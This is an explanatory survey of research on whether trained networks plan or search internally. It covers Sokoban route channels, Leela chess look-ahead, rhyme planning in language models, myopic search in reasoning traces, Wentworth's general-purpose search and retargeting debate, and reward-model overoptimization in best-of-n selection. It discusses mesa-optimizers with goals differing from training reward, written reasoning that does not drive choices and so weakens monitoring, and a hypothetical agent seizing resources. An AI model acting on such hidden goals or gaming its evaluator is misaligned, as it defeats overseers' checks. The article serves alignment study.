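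In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network trained on levels of 10 × 10 squares with four boxes, for two billion moves. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Earlier researchers suspected that networks of this design plan, partly because their solve rate rises by 4.7% when they get extra time to compute before the first move.

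### Reading the plan

The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, hold the plan.

Strong activity on a square in a "box-down" channel means the network is going to push a box down from that square. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right. The box-down channel is active on the box's square and the one below it, and the box-right channel is active on the next two squares of the route. Other path channels represent the player's own route or combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box has to cross a square going right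 and another has to cross it later going down, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over.

To check these labels, the researchers erased the channels' memory before each move, so the network had to recompute their contents from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

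The researchers then tried to control the network's next move by editing its channels, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play. They compared the results with those of edits based on *probes*, simple classifiers that earlier researchers had trained to identify the network's plan from its activity.

| What the researchers edited | Moves successfully redirected |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
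| Channels that mark the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player routes together | 88.1% |
| Box routes only | 86.3% |
| Player routes only | 53.2% |
| Box routes, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Player routes, using a probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows mostly show that the researchers found where the network stores its next move. The box routes are better evidence of planning because they include moves further in the future. The player's routes score lower because they affect the choice of move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter out the cases when it is.

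### How the network builds a route

The network draws routes on the board in four overlapping stages:

1. **Starting.** It activates a few squares next to the player, the boxes and the targets.
2. **Extending.** Sets of weights called *plan extension kernels* pass activity from each square to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They pass it more strongly in a straight line than round a corner, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go on.
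3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the route and weaken the moves that led there.
4. **Choosing.** Channels for different directions suppress one another on each square until only the strongest remains active. This is a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

One 20 × 20 level illustrates the pruning. A route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a fork, turned at a wall, and ran into a second wall. Negative activity spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the fork. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the activity at the second wall positive, the network kept the dead end and tried to join the two routes through the wall.

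They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity. The edit stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative activity. So the network does backtrack, but it represents all its routes at once and weakens one while another grows, rather than returning to an earlier position and starting on another line as a chess player might.

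The account also let the researchers improve the network. On a 40 × 40 version of the same level, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. It solved the level after the researchers scaled up the weights that maintain and extend its plans. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, the network succeeds at 1.2, and at 1.4 it gets stuck in a loop and can't abandon a wrong route.

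A simplified calculation suggests why the constant matters so much. A route that keeps 80% of its strength with each new square has 0.8^10 ≈ 11% left after ten squares. Multiplying the 80% by 1.2 leaves 0.96^10 ≈ 66%. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12^10, or about three times the original strength. A wrong route that strengthens as it grows would be hard to prune.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the main network, that pattern appeared within the first 1% of training. The result therefore seems stable for this design and game, but it is unknown whether other designs learn the same method. This design processes the board square by square, which may make it especially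 suited to drawing routes.

### Does it compare complete plans?

The candidates in this network are partial routes. Each starts beside a box, a target or the player and grows one square at a time, so the network never represents most possible plans. The evaluator is the strength of the activity along a route, which targets raise and obstacles lower. The selection rule is close to an argmax, but it compares only the directions in which a box could leave a single square.

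In one Sokoban level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared in the network's activity. While still extending them, the network settled on one at the box's square, with a slight bias in its weights towards "down" breaking the tie. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the alternatives compete and that a particular mechanism decides between them.

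The network does not compare routes by length, even though the training reward penalises every move. It usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first. To separate length from speed, the researchers started the network with two partial routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. Both routes reached it, and the network chose the longer one because its activity was stronger. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. This process somewhat resembles satisficing, since a route that connects early suppresses the others before they can finish.

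Two finished routes for one box can therefore compete, but the network doesn't add up their costs. No one has found a part of it that compares complete solutions to a level, which would include routes for all four boxes and an order for them. One of the network's outputs estimates future reward, and the researchers think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. This output gives a single estimate for the current situation rather than a score for each alternative. The researchers can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

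Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The search part of that definition fits well. The objective is harder to identify, because the network's tendency to take short routes comes from how fast activity spreads, not from a score. If we treat the strength of activity as the network's objective, it differs from the training reward. The difference is harmless here, but it led the network to take the longer route in the experiment.

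### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network had more help, because it learned to imitate the results of an AlphaZero-style search. As described earlier, Jenner and colleagues found that it represents the player's following move when it solves hard puzzles. They also found that one *attention head*, a component that copies information between squares, often carries this information from the square where the following move would land to the square where the immediate move would land. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. That is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%.

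Cruz found that the same head also matters for moves further ahead. On a separate set of 609 puzzles, he disrupted the squares that mattered to one line of play, and the network often switched to an alternative line. This is closer to evidence of search than finding that the network represents a single line, but it doesn't show how the network scores the alternatives.

Sandmann and colleagues later tested whether the training method explained why the network finds the correct move in some puzzles and then discards it. On those positions, they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network that move. The full engine, which adds a search around the network, can still recover the move, but it needs more search than it would if it used the network's second-to-last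 layer.

### Do language models choose rhymes in advance?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether it prepares for later tokens. After a first line ending in "fright", the model might select "night" first and then write a second line that leads to it. Or it might select a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. Both methods can produce the same couplet.

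In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhymes in advance. According to Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the Anthropic researchers found evidence that the information guiding the rhyme moves to the line break before the second line begins. Their method requires training extra components that make a model's calculations easier to read, which takes about as much computation as training a second model.

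Ma and Rui used methods that need less computation on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity, and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models' activity seems to carry information about later words in couplets that it doesn't carry in ordinary prose.

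Next they tested whether the models use this information, using *activation patching*, the method Jenner and colleagues had used on Leela. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", ran it again with "fright" replaced by "fear", and copied activity from the second run into the first at one position. If the model then rhymed with "fear", the activity at that position was guiding the rhyme. The table shows how often copying the activity in every layer changed the rhyme in this way, across five pairs of prompts.

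| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. In the other 13 models, the rate at the line break never exceeded 7%, and in most, the last word kept guiding the rhyme. The largest Gemma model's early layers also depended on the last word, but around layer 30 the influence moved to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had tested models from four families by adding the average difference in activity between two rhymes. According to Ma and Rui, that study also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

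The Anthropic result therefore doesn't hold for language models in general. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows no such transfer. Five pairs of prompts are also a small sample. Choosing a rhyme early is more like setting a subgoal than searching, and Ma and Rui's experiments don't show whether Gemma considers several rhyming words before settling on one sound.

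*Latent reasoning models*, which perform extra steps of internal computation before answering instead of writing out their reasoning, provide better evidence of internal comparison. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, tracks how one such model divides its probability among multiple-choice answers at each step. At first, no answer stands out. Then one becomes the most probable, typically a wrong answer that resembles the question in meaning, and the model either keeps it or switches to another. When it switches, the new answer is right 52% of the time, whereas switching at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three would be right a third of the time. However, the question supplies all the candidate answers, so the model only has to choose among them.

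### What probes and interventions can establish

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Llama model, yet changing the activity there had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that activity at the line break may simply carry traces of the rhyming word that the model doesn't use later. Similarly, the earlier Sokoban probes had combined path channels with channels that merely varied along with them, so edits based on those probes redirected fewer moves. A flexible probe can also learn to solve the task itself, so researchers often train the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

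Interventions can show that information affects the output, but their failures are hard to interpret. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the largest Gemma model. Replacing the top three heads together also did almost nothing, while replacing the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. If they had stopped at three, they might have concluded that attention heads play no part. A successful intervention can also mislead. Ma and Rui acknowledge that a model might respond to a rhyme inserted at the line break even if it doesn't normally use rhyme information from that position.

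Even a sound result from either method may not establish that a network searches. To establish search, researchers need to find more than one candidate inside the network, find what makes one stronger than another, and show that changing those strengths changes the choice. The Sokoban analysis does all of this for the routes of a single box. Researchers know much less about how Leela ranks the alternatives. The evidence on Gemma suggests that a future constraint guides the text, but this could happen with a single candidate.

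### Search written out in text

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read the alternatives a model considers in that text, but the text may not determine the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested the connection between the text and the answer with four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people.

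The researchers held a tournament of 1,404 games between 27 language models. They could obtain the full reasoning text for only 14 of the models. The developers of the others release only summaries, so the results don't cover leading proprietary models such as GPT-5. Another language model turned each of 9,696 reasoning texts into a search tree of every move considered in it, and the researchers checked a sample of these trees against ones made by people.

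Models that searched more won more often. The number of first moves they considered predicted winning, but looking further ahead did not once the researchers controlled for that number. The 14 models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, well short of the four to six estimated for people, though the two figures come from different methods.

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the written tree best predict the move. Suppose a text considers moves X and Y. The position right after X scores 5 and the position after Y scores 3, but the text also mentions a reply to X that reduces its score to 1 and a reply to Y that leaves it at 3. A player who uses the whole tree prefers Y, while a *myopic* player, who scores only the position right after each move, prefers X. In between, a player who gives the later positions a weight of γ values X at

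(1 − γ) × 5 + γ × 1 = 5 − 4γ,

and switches to Y when γ is above one half.

For every language model they analysed, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full tree, and the best-fitting γ was close to zero. The myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly 1,236 times, and the full-tree rule alone did so 512 times. The written tree still helped to predict the choice because it showed which first moves the model had considered. This information helped most for models that considered only a few first moves, so much of their decision depended on which moves they considered at all.

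The researchers also deleted parts of the text and had three of the models choose again, because a good fit can't show that the text causes the choice.

| Text removed | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Concluding paragraphs | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Conclusion and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs on the move's immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
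| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that look further ahead | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| Conclusion and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

The written reasoning influences the move, but the parts that look further ahead have almost no additional effect. The last row is less informative than it looks, because removing a rejected option should rarely change a choice, however the model made it. The main result also calls for caution for two reasons. First, a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may repeat a conclusion that the model reached after looking further ahead. Second, the evaluator already counts the opponent's unfinished rows, so a "myopic" player still detects many threats that a person would find by imagining the next move.

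Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often gets them wrong. These models still generate several first moves, judge each by its immediate result and tend to choose one that scores well, but much of the tree they write has little effect on the choice.

On mathematics problems, reasoning models seem to mostly stick with the first answer they reach. *First Try Matters*, a 2025 paper, compared the first candidate answer in each reasoning text with the final one, and found that final accuracy depended largely on whether the first candidate was right. After reaching that candidate, the models reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones. A satisficer would do the opposite, since the first answer to an easy problem is more often good enough.

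How much a model backtracks can also depend on its opening word. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, a 2026 paper, examined models trained on a mixture of straightforward reasoning and reasoning with frequent backtracking. Starting the text with "Okay" instead of "To" could change its structure, length and accuracy. Backtracking made the models worse at factual questions and better at arithmetic with altered rules, but by default they backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic.

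These experiments used a board game and questions with short answers. An agent that writes software or runs a business process can revise its plan using feedback after each action, so it may compare alternatives and backtrack differently. But the four-in-a-row results already matter for monitoring reasoning models, because a model may discuss a danger several moves ahead in its written reasoning and still choose its move as if it had never considered that danger.

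## Wentworth's account of general-purpose search

People can plan for almost anything, unlike the Sokoban network, which plans for one kind of puzzle. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of Benito, who works on the forum LessWrong. In about two years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas, moderate online debates and build a prototype of an office. He did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned a separate method for each. Wentworth attributes this flexibility partly to *general-purpose search*, a process that takes any problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. He expects training to produce such a process in AI systems too.

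### A trip to the grocery store

Wentworth illustrates the process with someone planning to buy groceries. There are a dozen stores in different places, so one is probably close to wherever the person is, and they can choose a store later. Their calendar is nearly full, so they look for an open time first. Then they can pick a store near whatever they are doing before or after. Next they remember that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, which means shopping just before going home, probably late in the day. They ignore the exact route and the space in the car.

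The calendar is a tight constraint because it rules out most plans, while the location of the stores is a slack one. Suppose the week has 84 possible hours, and there are 12 stores with five routes to each, which makes 84 × 12 × 5 = 5,040 complete plans. If four of the hours are free and only one of those comes just before going home, a person who starts with the tight constraints checks 84 hours, then four, then 12 stores, then five routes. That is 105 checks instead of up to 5,040. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, measures this narrowing in bits, where picking one option out of 2^N takes N bits. Picking one of the 5,040 plans takes 12.3 bits, and applying the calendar and freezer constraints provides 6.4 of them before the person considers any store.

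### Babble and prune

Wentworth contrasts this with *babble and prune*, or generating candidate solutions, discarding the unpromising ones and repeating. The shopper never compares two complete trips, and A* generates few complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle because it mostly works on partial routes to places such as Sacramento or Portland. Wentworth wrote the post after finding that people who doubted one of his alignment proposals pictured search as babble and prune.

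Leon Lang, commenting on the post, pointed out that chess players seem to try out possible moves, and that a computer listing the open stores must still go through a database. Wentworth replied that babbling works well on small problems but becomes hopeless as a problem gains dimensions, so most of the work is reducing a large problem to small ones. On this account the planner still considers a set of candidates, but they are hours and stores instead of whole trips. People may use both methods. The model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to four-in-a-row players adds every legal move to its search tree and prunes the weak ones, which is close to babble and prune.

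### A definition by input and output

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Evaluating the plan's consequences shows whether the process worked, but the process need not find the plan that way. It must solve a broad range of problems in some realistic environment, but not every problem, which would be computationally infeasible. Gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

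Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that it can plan for a new goal without being changed. A*, for example, can take any place on a map as its goal. AlphaZero is not retargetable in this way because its network estimates the chances of winning, so a user can't simply ask it to lose its queen as fast as possible. The General Problem Solver came closer to Wentworth's idea because its designers kept its methods separate from the subject matter.

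Retargetability also allows recursion. A process searching for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself with Sacramento as the destination. A process with Seattle built in as its destination would need a separate mechanism to find the route to Sacramento.

Several readers thought the definition was too broad. One asked whether it included a lookup table, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Oliver Sourbut raised a harder case, the standard matrix calculation that fits a line to data. It takes a wide range of inputs and returns the best answer without considering any alternative. Sourbut prefers to use "search" only for processes that propose an option and then evaluate it, even if they stop after one. Turner suggested the name "general-purpose planning", but Wentworth wanted a word that brings A* and similar algorithms to mind, because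 those algorithms don't look like babble and prune either.

Wentworth's definition is broader than that of Hubinger and colleagues, because a system can meet it without comparing any options. But if the system can retarget part of itself, the goal must enter that part somewhere, and researchers can look for that place.

However, they may not know what to look for. *Searching for Search* points out that an image classifier also narrows a huge range of possibilities, layer by layer, to a single label, yet this doesn't seem to be the kind of internal optimisation that worries alignment researchers. A network might also search over constraints, such as the threats in a chess position, and never represent a complete candidate plan. An experiment designed to detect candidate plans would then find nothing. No one knows what form a goal would take inside a learned search process, either.

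### Where the heuristics come from

Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialised. For example, straight-line distance helps with planning a driving route but not with moderating a debate. Wentworth proposes two ways a search could still be general.

A general-purpose search could generate heuristics as needed by relaxing the problem. For example, the shopper ignores every constraint except time, finds an hour that works, then adds the other constraints back. In the earlier A* example, by contrast, a programmer supplied the straight-line distance as the heuristic.

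Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because the planner must already know how to divide the problem into constraints and which ones to drop. Ten constraints can be kept or dropped in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and a shopper who kept the size of the car boot and dropped the calendar would learn nothing useful. Ho and colleagues found that people planning a route through a maze tend to leave out the obstacles that don't matter, but their experiments don't explain how people identify those obstacles. Relaxation does show that a general source of heuristics can exist, though much of the intelligence is still in choosing what to relax.

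The search could also rely on heuristics that suit many goals. For example, someone with a full calendar should check it first when planning a workout, a meeting or a holiday, but someone with plenty of free time should not. The heuristic depends much more on the person's circumstances than on what they want. Wentworth argues that this is because goals pursued in the same environment share constraints, such as the laws of physics and a limited supply of money, and the same few constraints usually cause the difficulty. He also appeals to *natural abstraction*, the hypothesis that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities. If so, controlling those quantities helps with many goals.

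This seems right for similar goals, but it can fail when goals differ. For example, "protect the queen" is a good rule for winning at chess but a terrible one for a player trying to lose the queen quickly, even though the board and the legal moves are the same.

### Why training might favour it

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training tends to favour simple algorithms, and that a search can be a compressed version of a complicated policy. A program that looks ahead in chess can be much shorter than a book of openings that recommends the same moves. Wentworth's version of the argument adds heuristics and recursion:

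1. Training favours compact policies, meaning those that need few of a network's parameters.
2. A system that faces varied problems in training must be able to solve a wide range of them to perform well.
3. A general method that can generate or share heuristics is more compact than a large collection of specialised methods.
4. Searching on subproblems is widely useful, and one process that accepts any subgoal is more compact than a separate process for each.

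He concludes that training will tend to produce a retargetable general-purpose search, provided that the network can represent one and its environment varies enough.

The argument for compactness is that more parameter settings produce a compact policy than a less compact one. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each with 16 possible values. A policy that needs exact values for 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 16^80 settings produce it. A policy that needs 50 exact values has only 16^50 settings. The compact policy has 16^30 (about 10^36) times as many, so training is far more likely to find it.

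Ivan Vendrov rejected this premise in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Vendrov defines search more narrowly than Wentworth does, as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Such a program may be short, but short programs can be slow. Bogosort, probably the shortest sorting program, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers' time. Training instead optimizes the parameters for a fixed amount of computation, and any computation a network uses to search can't be used to improve a direct response. The trained network might therefore be a loose collection of heuristics.

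Vendrov also doubted that networks have many free parameters. If they did, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100, but he wrote that performance fell dramatically after a factor of about two. He thinks training favours small parameter values rather than short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even if only half the directions were free, training would have a very large target. The free directions may also be combinations of parameters, so deleting parameters one at a time wouldn't reveal them. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity are related, and Vendrov agreed that a proof would matter a great deal to his view. Their exchange didn't settle the question, and the toy calculation can't either, because it assumes that every parameter is either fixed or entirely free.

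The claim that varied environments favour general methods is less disputed. Thane Ruthenis added, with Wentworth's agreement, that an agent facing situations it has never met can't have memorised the right responses. Vendrov himself allowed that training might select for search in randomised mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit. The Sokoban network fits his exception because it was trained on a great many levels, although nobody has shown that it can plan for any goal besides putting boxes on targets.

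Wentworth's point about general sources of heuristics partly changed Vendrov's mind. He called it a strong argument and wrote that he now expected algorithms like A* to emerge inside networks substantially more than before, despite the computation they require. He did not withdraw his objection to the compactness premise. Nathan Helm-Burger proposed testing the matter directly by checking whether an agent facing a new task creates new heuristics for it or reuses a few old ones.

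Whether recursion saves space depends on the network's design. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information through its layers once for each token, and each layer has its own parameters. *Searching for Search* explains that a transformer that needs the same subroutine five times in one pass has to learn it five times, which removes the saving. The Sokoban network avoids this by running through the same layers repeatedly. Reasoning models partly avoid it too, because they reuse all their parameters for every token and can write down a subgoal and return to it. The objection was therefore stronger in 2022, when language models usually answered immediately. But a model that could reuse a search routine doesn't necessarily have one, and Chen and colleagues found that the look-ahead in written reasoning had little effect on the models' moves.

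### Do people have it?

Wentworth cites people as proof that general-purpose search can exist. Vendrov thinks people are weak evidence about neural networks, because evolution had to fit the instructions for building a brain into a small genome and so favoured short descriptions far more strongly than training does.

A more radical objection is that people have no general planning process. On this view, what looks like long-term planning is a set of separate behaviours that people copy from one another. A teenager compares universities because that is what people do at the end of school. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead has picked up the habit of ordering food in advance, and another person who likes cake just as much may never think of it. It would be hard to explain this habit by trial-and-error learning, because the reward arrives a week after the action. These behaviours could have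 spread through a culture because they were useful, which would make people look more goal-directed than they are.

If this view is correct, AI systems might also learn to plan one behaviour at a time, and there might be no central search to find. The evidence for the view, like the evidence for the grocery example, is mostly introspection. People in the experiments of Correa and colleagues chose sensible subgoals in networks of icons that nobody could have taught them to navigate. But those journeys were only a few steps long. The view accepts that people have general methods for handling their immediate surroundings, and concerns plans that take weeks or years, which laboratory experiments seldom test. Wentworth partly agrees with it about everyday life, since he thinks most people spend most of their time acting on stored solutions and only occasionally use the search he describes.

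### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which Wentworth had posted five days earlier, prompted this account. It assumes that the AI system has an internal concept of something we would want it to pursue, such as human values or what its user intends, and that it contains a retargetable search process. Researchers would locate both and connect them so that the concept becomes the goal of the search.

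This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the system's goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it. They would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". He also expects researchers would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a misaligned system could form. Even then, he does not consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

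Wentworth's account does not require argmax over all plans. Researchers could also retarget a search that returns the first acceptable plan, although the damage from a slightly wrong target would depend on how strongly the search selects among plans.

Either assumption could fail. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that even if a system has concepts corresponding to what we care about, they could be very fuzzy. Wentworth suggests that a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous. That holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, and Vendrov warns that sufficiently capable systems that steer towards a goal without searching could also be lethal.

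Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that changing a model's goal may not change its plans enough. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, and the outcome then depends mostly on how it came up with those ten. Suppose a travel planner has learned to suggest fast ways of reaching the airport, and so considers the bus, the taxi and the train. If we change its goal to spending as little as possible, it picks the bus, even though cycling would be free, because it never considers cycling. Wentworth replied that relaxation generates suitable heuristics automatically, and that many other heuristics don't depend on the goal. The proposal therefore depends on his claims about heuristics as well as on the existence of a search process.

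### Calling a search routine and being one

Shah also noted that "contains a search process" could describe two different designs. In one, the whole system is a search. It has a model of the world and one goal, and everything it does comes from searching for plans to achieve that goal. Retargeting has a clear meaning in this design, but it is unclear why the search would be general. Since the goal never changes, training could fill the system with heuristics that work only for that goal.

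In the other design, the system calls a search routine when it needs a plan, and another part determines what to search for. The routine has to be general because it receives many different requests. Changing one request doesn't change the system's motives, just as Benito's employer retargets his planning with each new task without changing why he does the job. To control such a system, researchers would have to replace the part that makes the requests. Shah asked why training hadn't already installed a fixed goal in that part, such as getting a high reward, if one worked just as well.

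Wentworth had something like the second design in mind, but in his version the search does much of the goal-setting itself, by calling itself on one subproblem after another. Researchers would change only the outermost call, and the search would continue to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on, with search playing a minor role. There is little evidence so far that anyone has found the structure Wentworth describes. *Searching for Goals*, an attempt to redirect a small game-playing agent, found partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-term reasoning.

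### Why subgoals leave room for other subgoals

A search that calls itself handles far more subgoals than final goals. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subgoals, unlike final goals, carry an implicit condition not to make other subgoals much harder. Someone whose only goal in life is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they first need to buy cocoa powder, a melted oven or a smashed egg on the way to the shop would be a problem. The planner in the Sussman anomaly breaks the condition on subgoals when it finishes one in a way that blocks the other.

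The condition is broader in a restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or damage tools. Other chefs are working on their own orders, so the chef should put the eggs back where they expect to find them. Almost every order needs clean plates and counter space, so the chef should keep these available to everyone rather than seize them.

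Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building an AI that has no final goal and treats every goal as subject to the same conditions as a subgoal. They offer this as a research direction and have not worked out the mathematics.

The argument is convincing for chefs who share an aim, but it is much less clear why the system would consider anyone else's interests. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a chef devoted to the restaurant might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. A critic predicted that an agent built this way would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost any goal. Wentworth answered that the conditions would forbid this wherever it interfered with subgoals common to most final goals. That protects resources everyone needs,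 such as energy and materials, but many things people care about are useful for few other goals. Another commenter observed that the conditions that keep a kitchen working for its chefs do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches.

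## Best-of-n selection and quantilizers: how hard to select

The harder a search selects for a slightly wrong target, the more damage it does. The size of this effect is easier to see in a planner with no subgoals or heuristics, which only draws some plans, scores them and picks one.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose several plans are equally good, but the evaluator scores each with a random error. The planner takes the plan with the highest score, which the evaluator has usually overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which the forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its score by that much on average, even though each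 estimate is unbiased. The average shortfall grows with the number of options, to 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Turner's argument against maximising over all plans draws on this effect.

Real options differ in quality, which reduces the disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures after finding an error in their simulation, but still found that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more.

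Their remedy is to adjust each score towards what such options are usually worth. Suppose true values also follow a standard normal distribution. Half the variation in scores then comes from true value and half from error, so a plan's expected true value is half its score. In general, if both distributions are normal and centred on zero,

expected true value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)).

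A planner that makes this adjustment gets, on average, what it expects. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan. The adjustment affects the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. A plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. A plan that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2 × 1/2 = 1, so it is the better choice.

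### Light and heavy tails

Comparing more plans can still give better results despite the curse. With normal true values and normal errors, the winner of 10 plans has an average true value of 1.09, and the winner of 1,000 has 2.29. The winner of 1,000 also falls further short of its estimated value on average.

Whether this holds depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a plan scores 6. If values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6. But suppose values stay normal while the probability of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x³. A true value of 3 is still about 90 times less likely than a true value of 0, but an error of 6 is only 8 times less likely than an error of 3. A true value of 0 with an error of 6 is then about 11 times as likely as a true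 value of 3 with an error of 3, so a high score is mainly a sign of a large error.

A distribution like 1/x³ is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied picking at random among the options above a threshold as the threshold rises. They proved that if errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, the average true value of the chosen option rises without limit, provided that true values have no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, this average falls back to the average of all the options.

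The same thing can happen when a planner takes the best of n plans, because the winning score keeps rising with n. The last column below simulates a heavy tail by keeping scores exact except for one plan in a thousand, chosen at random, which gets an error of thousands or millions of points.

| Plans compared | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, rare huge errors |
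|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The evaluator with rare huge errors is better for choosing among 100 plans but useless for choosing among 10,000. Testing it only on small sets of plans would not reveal this problem.

### Best-of-n with a learned evaluator

Developers of language models use the same procedure, called *best-of-n sampling*. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, a *reward model* scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

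Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of increasing n. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

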